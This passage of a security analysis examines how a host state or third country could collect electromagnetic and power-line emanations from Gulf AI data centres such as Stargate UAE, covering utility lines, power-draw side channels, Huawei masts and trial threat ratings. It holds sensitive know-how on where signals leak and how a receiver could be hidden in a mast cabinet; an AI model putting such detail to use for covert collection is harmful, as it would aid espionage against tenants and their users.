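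Iran's threats give Gulf hosts another reason to guard these sites. In October 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and companies in the region not to provide "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI firms he accused of aiding attacks, EnterpriseAM reports. A government that takes such a threat seriously will want patrols and cameras around the campus. These could also catch someone installing a receiver, if the guards know what to look for.

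The main objection is that the guards answer to the host. If the host's intelligence service wanted to collect emanations, the guards could let its technicians in and keep everyone else out, including Americans looking for those technicians. The host could have more privacy around a restricted campus than on a city street, where the tenant's staff can at least walk past. More cameras and radio equipment on the perimeter would also give the host places to hide a receiver. Replacing the gate guards with Americans would help only on the land the tenant controls.

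Some operators now prefer to protect their sites through secrecy. Oracle is adding data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but avoids disclosing all their locations so that hostile actors cannot find them, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). A foreign intelligence service might overlook an unmarked building among other commercial buildings, but not a 5-gigawatt campus. The host country will usually know about both, however, because it approves construction and sees the demand for power.

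Oracle's customers have also begun asking about a "digital embassy", by which the company means a cloud service that can move from, say, Abu Dhabi to another country and keep its sovereign status. Moving could preserve a service after an attack, but it would not recover information that a neighbour had already collected, and the new site would need its own check of who controlled the surrounding land.

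A prospective tenant can test the difference between guarding and authority by asking whether its own staff would be allowed to search a contractor's van parked 150 metres from the hall without warning anyone. If the van is on the tenant's leased land, a well-written lease and site rules could allow the search. If it is on the next plot, the staff would probably have to call G42's guards or the Emirati police, and the tenant would again be relying on the host.

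## Power, cooling and telecommunications supplied by the host

Even if a tenant can search every van near its hall, cables and pipes still run under the fence. Signals weaken quickly in air but carry farther along a conductor, so the 2.5 kilometres between the middle of the UAE-US AI Campus and its edge may offer little protection against eavesdropping through these lines. The host state owns most of the companies at the other end, and their staff have routine reasons to dig, measure and repair.

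### Why distance helps less along a wire

In free space a signal loses about 22 decibels between 200 metres and 2.5 kilometres. Along a cable the loss builds up with length instead:

$$L = \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\alpha$ is the cable's loss per kilometre, which depends heavily on frequency. If a power cable loses 1 decibel per kilometre for slow variations and 40 for very fast ones, then over the same 2.3 kilometres the slow signal keeps more than half its power, while the fast one loses 92 decibels, or almost all of its power. These values are illustrative, but long cables do generally carry slow signals well and fast ones badly.

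A hall's power draw rises and falls over seconds or hours as jobs start, pause and finish, so slow variations show the timing of jobs. The traces of an encryption key are in much faster and fainter variations, because a single use of the key takes a tiny fraction of a second on one processor.

### From the hall to the host's equipment

Electricity reaches a chip through a substation, transformers that lower the voltage, usually a backup system with batteries, and a power supply in the rack. Each of these absorbs some of the fast variation in a signal travelling back from the chip, but none can hide a lasting rise in demand, because the grid has to supply every extra megawatt.

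Filters have the same limit. A simple one, made of a coil and a capacitor, weakens a signal of frequency $f$ above its cut-off $f_c$ by roughly

$$A \approx 40\log_{10}\left(\frac{f}{f_c}\right) \text{ decibels.}$$

A filter with a cut-off of 1 kilohertz weakens a 20-kilohertz signal by about 52 decibels. But the filter has to pass the 50-hertz supply, so it also passes a load change that happens once a second, because that changes the size of the 50-hertz current. Transformers pass slow changes for the same reason. They break the direct electrical connection, but some fast signals can still cross between the windings.

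Ownership of the last transformer determines where the tenant's control ends. A 200-megawatt hall draws about 920 amperes at 132 kilovolts, which a few large cables can carry. At 11 kilovolts it draws about 11,000 amperes and might need more than 20 cable circuits. Each circuit would serve a smaller block of machines, so a measurement on one would reveal more about that block. If the tenant owns the substation, fewer lines cross its boundary and the utility's meter measures only the hall's total load.

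Metal cooling pipes can conduct electrical signals, but these are easier to block because a short non-conductive section largely stops them. The water's temperature and flow would still show how hard the machines were working, though only on a scale of minutes. Coolant usually circulates in closed loops between the racks and chillers outside. If the chillers stand on the tenant's land, the main pipe crossing the fence brings in replacement water. If a separate company supplies chilled water, the pipes run all the way to its plant. Epoch AI's site profile, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, lists the cooling type as unknown.

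Earthing is harder to deal with because the operator cannot disconnect it without endangering staff. Earth conductors join cabinets, building steel and cable sheaths, and may connect to the landlord's substation. High-frequency stray currents can leave the building along these conductors. Soil disperses the currents, but a cable sheath may carry them farther.

Control wiring links meters, alarms, chillers and safety switches to a control room that the landlord may run. Copper control wires can pick up signals from cables beside them, but the data they are meant to carry could be more useful to a spy, since a building-management system may report the power use and temperature of every row of racks.

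Optical fibre is the least likely of these lines to carry emanations, because glass does not conduct electricity, though some fibre cables have metal armour or a tracing wire that does. Whoever runs the fibre can see how much traffic passes and when, even if the tenant encrypts it, but that is ordinary communications interception rather than TEMPEST.

| Line | Likely first point outside the tenant's control | What can leave along it | What reduces it |
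|---|---|---|---|
| Power feeder | Utility's or landlord's substation | Slow changes in load; some fast signals | Filters for fast signals; batteries for slow ones |
| Cooling or water pipe | Landlord's pipework or chilled-water plant | Fast signals in metal; heat load in the water | Non-conductive section, for electrical signals only |
| Earthing | Shared earth or cable sheath | Fast stray currents | Careful bonding; separation from neighbours |
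| Copper control wire | Landlord's control room | Picked-up signals; building data | Fibre for pickup; limits on what the system reports |
| Optical fibre | Carrier's connection point | No electrical signal through the glass | Cable without metal parts |

### What measurements of power draw have shown

The strongest recent measurement used a data-centre chip, unlike the attacks on weights described earlier. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Its classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Most of the useful variation in the current was below about 20 kilohertz. Training was especially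 recognizable at the step where the program updates the weights.

The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. For three of them, a detector built to resist such disguises caught training at least 99 percent of the time, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. These methods identify the kind of job running on one chip but do not recover the model.

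A utility's meter covers thousands of chips at once, and there is less evidence at that scale. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers an inspector who reads a meter outside the chips while the operator tries to hide a training run. The study had no real data from a whole site, so it tested its method only on simulated data centres, with one dominant job running alongside smaller ones. The paper acknowledges that other loads can look like training.

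Simple arithmetic suggests why the kind of job might survive the mixing. Take the hypothetical hall of 2,000 racks and suppose each rack's draw varies by 10 kilowatts. If the racks vary independently, the variations partly cancel, and the total varies by about

$$10 \times \sqrt{2000} \approx 447 \text{ kilowatts,}$$

or 0.2 percent of 200 megawatts. If all the racks rise and fall together, the total varies by 20 megawatts, or 10 percent. Large training runs tend towards the second pattern because the machines work in step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier study of cloud data centres in which synchronized peaks left training with only about 3 percent of spare power capacity, against about 21 percent for inference.

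A host might not need a fast meter to tell training from inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training can keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so hour by hour it looks like a steady industrial load. Inference load varies with what users ask for. Running both in the same hall would make them harder to tell apart. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modelled such a mixture, using job records from an MIT cluster and request records from Microsoft's cloud, and found that it smoothed total demand but left short, sharp changes.

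Power readings are poorly suited to recovering a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 trillion bits. Even if every recorded bit described the weights, which is impossible, a meter taking one 16-bit reading per second would need about 16,000 years to record that many bits, and one taking 40,000 readings per second would need about 145 days. In practice, almost all the recorded data would reflect the combined activity of thousands of machines.

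This calculation does not rule out the theft of an encryption key, which may be only 256 bits long. A key is better protected by the difficulty of measuring its traces from the substation. Those traces are fast and come from one machine, so filters, long cables and the noise of neighbouring machines all make them harder to measure there. Someone who could measure a single rack's power supply inside the hall would avoid much of that difficulty.

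The host could plausibly learn from outside the data centre when a tenant starts a large training run, how long it lasts and when the tenant's service is busiest. A competitor would value this information, and a saboteur could use it to time an attack. The two detection papers describe methods with a more benign purpose, which is to let outsiders check how a data centre is using its chips without having to trust the operator, but an intelligence service could use the same meter readings.

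### Who supplies Abu Dhabi and Stargate UAE

Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) buys and supplies all the water and power used in Abu Dhabi emirate, according to a joint release from TAQA and EWEC. EWEC also forecasts demand and decides which power stations run. The trade publication MEES calls it the "state offtaker", the state company that buys the stations' output. TAQA is a state-controlled energy company that owns power stations and, through its subsidiaries, the emirate's transmission and distribution networks. A tenant can't easily bypass the two companies because, The National reports, the UAE does not yet let companies sign their own power purchase agreements.

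Nuclear, solar and gas plants are to power the whole campus, according to Converge Digest. One of them is a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra, which TAQA and EWEC are building for data centres. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) describes it as backup for a large solar and battery project. The gas plant should open by May 2027, too late for Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, which Epoch AI expects in December 2026. The two buildings that make up those 200 megawatts will presumably start on the existing grid. In its update of 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed no working capacity, but its latest satellite image was a year old. The feeder and substation that will serve the buildings are not publicly known.

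Some accounts describe Stargate UAE as generating its own power, and Mordi, relaying the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports four AE94.3 gas turbines from the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia on the site. According to Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project*, TAQA ordered four AE94.3A turbines for Al Dhafra and will own and run the plant under a 24-year contract with EWEC. These are probably the same turbines. If so, the state would still control the power station, though "on-site" generation would shorten its connection to the campus.

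If the tenant owned its generators and had no grid connection, the utility would have no electricity meter to read, although the flow of gas to the generators would still rise and fall with the load. Abu Dhabi offers a "self-supply" licence for such generators, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). Batteries could keep the draw from the grid steady without a separate power station, but they would have to be large to smooth out a training run's changes over hours rather than seconds.

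No telecommunications carrier for Stargate UAE is publicly known. Cisco is supplying network equipment for the cluster, but that doesn't show who will own the fibre outside it. The most likely candidates are e& and du, the country's two main operators. The state is the dominant shareholder in both, and both already work with American cloud companies. Chambers lists a $544 million data centre by du with Microsoft and a $1 billion cloud expansion by Amazon Web Services with e&.

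### Saudi Arabia and the Humain site at Oxagon

In Saudi Arabia, the state-controlled Saudi Electricity Company runs most of the grid. The Public Investment Fund, which backs Humain, is also the majority owner of stc, the largest telecommunications company. An American tenant of Humain could therefore have the same fund as an investor in both its landlord and its carrier.

The arrangements for Humain's project with DataVolt at Oxagon are less clear than those in Abu Dhabi. Oxagon is part of NEOM, a development owned by the fund, and NEOM set up its own energy and water utility, Enowa. Enowa is a plausible supplier, but no power or telecommunications contract for the Humain site is publicly confirmed. The tenant would need to see those contracts to know where its control of the lines ends.

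### Measuring, entering and cutting off

A state-owned utility gives its government a place to measure emanations, a reason to enter the site and the ability to cut supply. The ability to cut supply gets the most attention, as an obvious means of pressure, but has almost no bearing on an emanation rating because equipment without power emits no signals. An outage could matter indirectly if it brought repair crews inside.

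Supplying the power gives the host a place to measure it, which weakens one of the usual restraints on spying, the risk of discovery. The released fragments of the TEMPEST ratings suggest that this risk was a factor in the ratings. A receiver hidden in a van would embarrass the host if someone found it, but a utility is expected to have a meter at the substation. The host could add a better instrument there without a cover story, and the tenant might never see it.

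NSTISSC includes power and telephone crews in the CTTA's review because maintenance gives them a reason to enter. Zawya reports that the state-owned contractor ALEC has been installing the mechanical and electrical systems at Stargate UAE. G42's Khazna is the developer, so it may remain responsible for switchgear and chillers after OpenAI and Oracle take over the computers. Public accounts do not include this division of work. A tenant should want it in writing, because a technician servicing a power unit beside the racks gets much closer to a usable signal than anyone at the fence.

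Foreign contractors complicate the threat rating for host-supplied power. Cook (2025), in *Ansaldo Energia Supplies AE94.3A Turbines, Generators for Al Dhafra Plant*, reports that Ansaldo will monitor the plant around the clock. China Energy Engineering Corporation will build Taweelah C, a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant due in 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026). Saudi and Singaporean investors will hold 60 percent of the company that operates and maintains it. A contractor at a distant power station would learn almost nothing about a single data hall, because the station feeds the whole grid. The same contractor would be a much greater concern if it worked on the campus substation.

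More tenants would also mean more shared lines. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus. If several of them used one cable corridor, each tenant's contractors could have a legitimate reason to open it.

### What US practice watches during utility works

For new SCIFs abroad that are outside an ambassador's authority, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center lets uncleared workers install major utilities and feeder lines while surveillance technicians watch. The technicians must observe the work where lines enter the perimeter and whenever crews fill a trench.

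Those choices suggest that the drafters feared hidden wires. An extra wire could bypass the walls and filters at the entry point, and once a trench is filled, nobody can check what lies in it without digging. The site security manager may also require escorts for work outside the SCIF that could affect its security, which would cover a contractor opening a cable duct nearby.

Utilities serving other areas may not pass through a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves protective measures. On a campus, this would discourage a landlord from running a neighboring tenant's power cable through a protected hall. Installations on an adjoining roof are exempt from the limits on buying materials if nothing penetrates the SCIF, so the exemption would not cover chillers with pipes running down into the hall.

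A private company could follow most of this on its own plot. It could hire people with similar training and vetting in place of observers with top secret clearances. Its building contract could forbid crews from filling a trench until an observer had inspected and photographed it. This would add some delay but would scale fairly well, since even a very large hall has far fewer trenches and entry points than cables.

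Outside its plot, the company would depend on the utility. TAQA's crews might let the company's observer attend, but a commercial lease would not oblige them to wait for one. It may also be too late to observe the work for the first two Stargate UAE buildings, since ALEC is so far along there. If nobody watched the trenches on the company's behalf, the company could reopen some of them or treat every line outside its walls as untrusted. If it treated the lines as untrusted, it would rely on filters and non-conductive pipe sections just inside the wall, which would protect it only if its own staff had installed them and still controlled who serviced them.

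## Chinese-built network equipment near the campus

The companies most likely to carry Stargate UAE's data, e& and du, also run the country's mobile networks, and du builds part of its network with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. American officials have warned for years that China could spy through such equipment, but their public warnings concern phone calls, data traffic and military radio, not emanations from computers. There is little public evidence on whether a mast beside a campus could pick up those emanations.

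### What is installed

du and Huawei launched 5G-Advanced, an upgrade of 5G, on the live Emirati network in August 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *du, Huawei target 10Gbps 5G-A upgrade in UAE* (2026). In March 2026 they signed a memorandum on a second phase. du's announcement, carried in Zawya's *Du and Huawei partner to deliver 10gbps network experience through 5G-A technology*, covers the radio masts, the links between them and the core, which is the central system that connects users and routes their data. A memorandum is weaker than a purchase contract, so it shows what du intends rather than how much Huawei equipment it already has.

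Less is public about e&. In June 2026 it awarded a contract for a new mobile network to a "strategic infrastructure partner" that it did not name, as Zawya's *E& secures global leadership with world's first commercial U6GHz network* reports. Huawei is a plausible candidate because its representatives joined e&, du and the Emirati regulator at a ceremony for the same technology that spring, but Nokia's representatives also attended, according to Zawya's *UAE launches world's first commercial U6GHz network, advancing path to 10Gbps connectivity*.

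In August 2026, stc and Huawei started up a new antenna system in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, that carries traffic between masts by radio (Mediasat, *Huawei представила антену, яка скорочує їх кількість на базових станціях 5G*, 2026). stc also has a multi-year 5G agreement with the Swedish supplier Ericsson (Tanner, *Ericsson signs multi-year deal with stc to expand 5G network*), so the Saudi network has both Chinese and Swedish suppliers.

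Chinese companies also run cloud services in both countries. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba Cloud has had a data centre in Dubai since 2016. For an emanation rating, these buildings matter only if a campus stands next to one. Huawei's share of government systems is harder to establish. In September 2026 it was the lead strategic partner of a cybersecurity fair in Dubai, where it exhibited products for "critical sectors", according to WAM's *Huawei showcases embedded intelligence vision at GISEC Global* (2026), but this is not evidence of who bought them.

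None of these announcements shows that a Huawei mast is near a particular campus. To find out, a tenant would have to ask the operators or send someone to look.

### G42's break with Huawei

G42's own data centres used to run on Huawei equipment. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) cited a New York Times report that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which had supplied its technology infrastructure. Within about a week, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, which Fortune (2023) notes had included servers. According to DIGITIMES, another G42 executive, Talal Kaissi, said the company had been talking to Microsoft about replacing its infrastructure since the end of 2022.

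Microsoft's April 2024 investment in G42 required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, according to the New York Times report cited in Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft's G42 AI Deal 'Positive' As It Ousted Huawei*. Fortune (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the effort to work with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development".

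These commitments differ because a company could stop buying from Huawei and still run its old Huawei servers for years unless it also agreed to remove them. Nobody has published an inspection or inventory that shows whether G42 finished removing its Huawei servers. Microsoft and the US government may have checked privately, and the approval of chips for G42 in November 2025 suggests that officials were satisfied on some points. G42 said it would run those chips under its own compliance framework, which Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* describes as approved under Commerce Department guidelines. The framework is some evidence about controls on the new chips, but it reveals very little about the old servers.

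Technology may also have moved from the UAE to China. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US agencies had learned in 2022 of G42 technology reaching Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* adds that it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and that the UAE may not have broken any law. If the account is right, it affects how far Washington can rely on G42's judgement, and replacing servers would not have prevented the transfer.

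The Saudi company Humain has made a similar promise. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told American officials that it would not buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). But the promise does not bind the telecom operator stc, although the same state fund backs both companies. G42's promise has the same gap, because the masts outside its campus belong to du and e&.

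### Reading, disrupting and receiving

Arguments about Huawei often fail to distinguish between three things a hostile intelligence service might do with network equipment: read the traffic passing through it, disrupt the network, or put a receiver on a mast or in a cabinet.

Reading traffic requires access to equipment on its route, and a tenant can hide the content by encrypting its data before it leaves the hall. Disrupting traffic requires control of the same equipment or a way to jam it. Disruption could interrupt a service but would not disclose the weights, and a tenant can reduce the harm by buying a second fibre route from another carrier.

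The mast offers shelter and power near the hall, so it could be useful for receiving emanations even if the tenant never sent any data through it. Encrypting the tenant's traffic does not prevent this, because the machines leak signals while they work on decrypted data.

The table sets out what a collector would need and how much of it an ordinary base station provides.

| Need | What a base station supplies |
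|---|---|
| Suitable receiver | Only for the mobile bands it is built to use |
| Closeness | Depends on the site; indoor units can be within metres |
| Power | Yes, often with batteries |
| A way to send data out | Yes, a high-capacity link |
| An excuse for being there | Yes, including for maintenance visits |

The receiver is the main thing missing. Base stations have filters that reject signals outside their own bands, since those would interfere with calls. The new e& network will use 6,425 to 6,775 megahertz, and nobody has shown publicly that a data hall leaks anything useful there. Within that band the station would be a capable listener. It will have 256 transmit-and-receive chains, against 64 in a standard 5G station, and combining the signals from all of them could improve reception over a single chain by up to

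$$10\log_{10}(256) \approx 24 \text{ decibels.}$$

That would roughly make up for the loss between 200 metres and 2.5 kilometres. But the station would also receive signals from phones and other masts in the same band, all far stronger than a computer's leakage. Its software would also have to keep raw signals that it normally discards.

A manufacturer could build in a receiver that covers a wider range of frequencies. Eduardo Rojas, a radio engineer at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told CNN that a device could pass American certification and later start listening on other bands when triggered. He said that proving a device had this ability would mean dismantling it down to its semiconductors.

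It would be simpler to hide a separate receiver in the cabinet and connect it to the power and the data link. Anyone with a key could do this without Huawei's involvement, including the operator's staff, a maintenance contractor or the host's own intelligence service, and it would work equally well in an Ericsson cabinet. Removing Huawei equipment therefore removes the manufacturer's means of access, but someone could still hide a receiver in the replacement cabinet.

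A modern mast's link could probably carry the data from a modest recording. Digitizing 20 megahertz of spectrum, at 20 million samples a second with two 16-bit values per sample, produces 640 megabits a second, or about 7 terabytes a day. An attentive operator would notice that much traffic, but the collector could process the recording on site and send only the results. du's plans with Huawei include AI-based network management, so du might come to rely on Huawei's software to spot unusual traffic from Huawei's own equipment.

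The distance between the network equipment and the campus's machines could change most once the campus is running. du's agreement includes indoor systems for shopping centres, hotels, airports and exhibition halls. Data halls are not on the list, but their thick walls block phone signals, and a tenant might want coverage for its staff. In free space, a unit 25 metres from the machines would receive a signal from them 40 decibels stronger than a unit 2.5 kilometres away would. A tenant could avoid this by installing its own system in the offices and banning phones from the hall, as SCIFs generally do.

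The e& announcement also mentions future "Integrated Sensing and Communication", in which a mobile network detects objects from reflections of its own signals, much as radar does. If masts routinely recorded and analysed reflections, an unusual recording would be harder to notice, though the masts would still be designed for the network's own signals.

### The American investigation reported in 2022

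The best-documented case of Huawei equipment near sensitive sites is in the United States. From late 2011, the regional phone company Viaero installed Huawei equipment across its network of about 1,000 towers in five western states, some of them near nuclear missile silos. Lillis reports in *FBI investigation determined Chinese-made Huawei equipment could disrupt US nuclear arsenal communications* that the FBI first became suspicious because Huawei seemed to be selling to rural companies at a loss. Investigators then examined the equipment and concluded that it could capture and disrupt restricted military communications, including those of the command in charge of nuclear weapons.

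In October 2022, members of Congress asked the Pentagon for a classified briefing on the findings. In their letter, published by the House Oversight Committee (2022), they noted that one tower was a third of a mile (about 540 metres) from a missile silo in Montana. The Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in early 2021 and subpoenaed information about Huawei's handling of data, according to SiliconANGLE's *U.S. investigates claims Huawei is spying on military communications* (2022). A US official told CNN in July 2022 that the investigation was moving slowly.

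CNN based its account on more than a dozen anonymous sources and did not establish whether anyone intercepted data and sent it to China. Huawei denied that its equipment could operate in military radio bands and said it had never been involved in a malicious cybersecurity incident. The Chinese government denied spying. Specialists quoted in The War Zone's *Nuclear Experts Question Possible Effects Of Chinese Cell Towers* questioned the possible effects on the missile silos.

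Even if the FBI was right, it was describing the capture of deliberate radio transmissions, which are far stronger than the signals computers leak. The finding supports the idea that a mast can hold a receiver its buyer doesn't know about, but it provides no evidence that such a receiver could pick up leaked signals from a data hall.

The same report describes another case, closer to that of a building used as a listening post. In 2017 the Chinese government offered to pay for a garden in Washington with a 70-foot pagoda on high ground two miles from the Capitol. Chinese officials wanted to bring in the materials in diplomatic pouches, which American customs officers may not open. US officials stopped the project before construction, so nobody found a device. Their worry about the materials resembles the reasoning behind the SCIF procurement rules.

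### The F-35 sale and Khalifa port

The same concerns affected a US arms sale to the UAE. Washington had agreed to sell it 50 F-35 fighters as part of a $23 billion package, but the Emiratis suspended the talks in December 2021 (AP, 2021). Washington was worried about Chinese influence, including Huawei's role in the Emirati 5G network. It had reportedly pressed the UAE to remove Huawei hardware by 2027, when deliveries were due to start, while Abu Dhabi wanted more time to find replacements at a similar price (Overt Defense, 2021).

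An Emirati official gave other reasons for suspending the talks: technical requirements, restrictions on how the country could use the aircraft, and cost (Ynetnews, *UAE told the U.S. it will suspend talks on F-35 jets*). Nobody has explained publicly how the 5G network would have endangered the aircraft, and these reports don't discuss signals leaking from computers.

In the dispute, Washington asked an ally to change its mobile network in return for sensitive technology, but the public terms for AI chips contain no such demand. du launched its 5G-Advanced network with Huawei a few months after the presidents unveiled the campus, and du's 2026 memorandum extends Huawei's role into the period when Washington had wanted the equipment removed. American policy has also been inconsistent. By late 2025 President Trump was saying he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia, where stc also works with Huawei.

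A Chinese shipping company runs a terminal at Khalifa port, about 80 kilometres north of Abu Dhabi. American officials believed that China was building a military facility inside the port, and the UAE halted the work in 2021 under US pressure. Two sources told CNN (2021) that ships of a type the Chinese military typically uses to collect signals intelligence had entered the port disguised as commercial vessels. Officials disagreed about how much the Emiratis knew of China's intentions.

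The UAE embassy said the country had never planned or intended to host a Chinese military base. Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser, later confirmed that the UAE had stopped construction at the Chinese port project after American objections, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE halts construction at Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi*. Intelligence reports leaked in 2023 described renewed building at the port, including a walled site for military storage. Emirati officials had said they found no evidence for the American claims, the South China Morning Post reports.

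Signals intelligence ships usually listen for radio and radar, and the port is a poor place to collect a data hall's emanations. A campus near Al Dhafra Air Base would be more than 50 kilometres away. At 50 kilometres, a signal in free space is 48 decibels weaker than at 200 metres, and the curve of the Earth would weaken it further.

A more relevant but less well-supported report is Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*. It cites two unnamed former officials who said that around 2020 the US assessed that the UAE was hosting Chinese military personnel at Zayed Military City, a base in Abu Dhabi. According to the article, the Emiratis refused a US request to enter part of the base. The former officials feared that the Chinese could gather intelligence on US forces from there, but would not say how the US reached its assessment or what the personnel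 were doing. It is unclear whether the personnel are still there, and neither the Emirati nor the Chinese embassy replied to the outlet's questions.

If the account is accurate, a third-country service worked from land that the host would not let Americans inspect. The host could likewise refuse to let a tenant search a neighbouring plot. The officials did not claim that anyone there collected emanations, and no public report of the other disputes includes that claim.

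### How a rating would count Chinese sites

American rules account for threats near a site even in a friendly country. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells officials to evaluate the threats to each proposed SCIF individually and to add protection where a risk factor is significant. Its warning about diplomatic missions of countries with a high or critical technical threat rating applies regardless of the host's relations with Washington. Officials could therefore justify extra countermeasures at a SCIF near China's embassy in Abu Dhabi without making any judgment about the Emirati government. The embassy would matter much less to a campus far away in the desert.

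Network equipment is harder to classify. Du is an Emirati company, so a mast it owns is not a Chinese "establishment" under a literal reading of the 1993 instruction, *NSTISSI No. 7000*, even if Huawei made every part of it. A depot where Huawei keeps staff and tools is more likely to qualify. A CTTA could still consider the mast as part of the site's general threat, particularly if Huawei technicians visited it.

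The ODNI checklist avoids the problem because its 100-metre question is about control and access. A locked mast compound that du controlled would count whether Huawei or Ericsson had supplied the equipment. This makes sense for emanations, because either company's equipment could contain a receiver.

A mast is also easier to deal with than an embassy, because the UAE can order du to open a cabinet or move a mast but cannot search Chinese diplomatic premises without China's consent. Washington could ask for a list of the masts around the campus and their suppliers, the right to inspect them without notice, and an escort for anyone who services them. That would be more useful against emanations than removing Huawei from the whole country, and much cheaper. American phone companies applied for money to remove about 24,000 pieces of Chinese equipment. Congress had provided $1.9 billion by 2022,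 which was more than $3 billion short. The full cost works out at roughly $200,000 apiece, so replacing a few dozen pieces around one campus might cost several million dollars.

Huawei has accepted the principle of outside checks for cybersecurity. Its chief security officer in the UAE, Abdulaziz Al Nuaimi, said in September 2026 that trust depends on evidence and independent verification rather than promises alone, according to Al Bayan's *«هواوي»: المنطقة تشهد تحولاً كبيراً نحو تبني «المرونة السيبرانية»*. Checking for emanation collection would also require opening the cabinets and comparing the hardware with an approved design.

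### Whether the Gulf is unusual

Many other countries have used Huawei equipment, including close American allies. In 2020 the United Kingdom ordered its operators to remove it from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Germany was among the later countries to consider removal, according to ABI Research's *Replacing China* (2024). Telenor, Norway's largest operator, chose Ericsson in 2019 to replace Huawei in its radio network. India left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, although Indian operators had used the company's equipment in older networks. Lillis found that companies in the United States had taken down none of the equipment two years after Congress funded the removal programme.

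Spain is the closest parallel to the Gulf dispute. In July 2025 the chairmen of the US Senate and House intelligence committees asked for a review of intelligence sharing with Spain because its interior ministry was storing court-ordered wiretaps on Huawei equipment. The Spanish government replied that the system posed no security risk. The following month it cancelled a separate contract for Huawei equipment in the national research network. That dispute was about access to stored data, but a Huawei mast next to a Spanish data hall would raise the same question about emanations as a mast next to an Emirati data hall.

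It would be unfair to mark down a Gulf campus merely because Huawei equipment is in the country. An American tenant at Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, might have a phone mast much closer to its machines than a tenant in the middle of the Emirati desert site. The more important difference is who could act on a complaint. In Britain, the tenant would deal with a landlord, a phone company and a police force that are separate from one another. In Abu Dhabi, the state has a controlling or dominant interest in all three, so it could have a suspect equipment cabinet opened within hours or stop anyone from opening it.

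## Whether a site abroad could be rated low

The United States assigns threat ratings to locations rather than to individual buildings. NSTISSC writes of facilities "located in" a high, medium or low threat environment, so two halls on the same street share a rating even if one is enclosed in steel and the other has windows. A builder therefore cannot get a low rating through better construction, just as better construction cannot put a SCIF in Category III.

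The builder can still reduce the remaining risk, which depends on how likely someone is to try to collect signals, how likely they are to get anything useful, and how much harm the loss would do. The rating covers only the first factor. Shielding lowers the second, and keeping the best models elsewhere lowers the third. A well-shielded hall in a high-threat environment may therefore be safer than an unshielded hall in a low-threat one.

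The host government has more influence over the rating than the builder does. It could expel another country's intelligence officers, or let American inspectors search the land around a campus. But the rating is secret, so the host might never learn whether these steps changed it.

American inspectors do not require a low rating either. Under the checklist on STIG Viewer, they check, at overseas sites in particular, that the risk assessment covers emanations and that its writers consulted the CTTA. They mainly check that someone has "properly considered and documented" the risk. A company could consider and document the risk in the same way in any country, although it would need its own specialist in place of the CTTA.

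### A trial rating of four hosts

The ratings below are inferences from public information, and no official has confirmed them. They use the three TEMPEST grades, not the State Department's four levels. The lower end of each range applies if the unknown facts favour the host, and the upper end applies if they do not.

The first three questions concern the country, which is what an annual threat assessment would cover. The last two fit better in a CTTA's review of one site, but they are included here because they affect how easily someone could collect signals without getting caught.

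| Question | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Norway | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's ability and motive to collect | Ability unknown but affordable; motive from its own AI ambitions | Ability unknown but affordable; motive from its own AI ambitions | Probably able; weak motive | Probably able; some motive and no alliance |
| Third-country services | Reported Chinese military presence around 2020 | Chinese companies active; little else public | Russian interest in the far north | Long Russian military ties |
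| Cost of discovery | High for the host, which needs American chips; lower for others | High for the host, whose chips still need licences; lower for others | Very high for the host; lower for others | Moderate for the host; lower for others |
| Legal authority to search beyond the tenant's plot | Host only | Host only | Host only, but police are separate from landlord | Host only, but police are separate from landlord |
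| Control of power and data lines | State | State | Private landlord; state-owned national grid | Private landlord and carrier; power supplier unconfirmed |
| **Trial range** | **Medium to high** | **Medium to high** | **Low to medium** | **Medium to high** |

The UAE has a great deal to lose if its own services are caught. It could lose the chips, and *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reports that its sovereign fund, Mubadala, owned 82 percent of GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that supplies the Pentagon. But the state also controls the landlord and the utilities, which makes its services less likely to be caught.

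Third-country intelligence services keep the UAE from being rated low. Former US officials have claimed that, around 2020, Chinese military personnel worked from an Emirati base that Americans could not fully inspect. If the claim was right and the personnel are still there, a capable service may have a protected place to operate from in the country, and a high rating would be reasonable. If the personnel have left, or the claim was wrong, a medium rating seems more likely.

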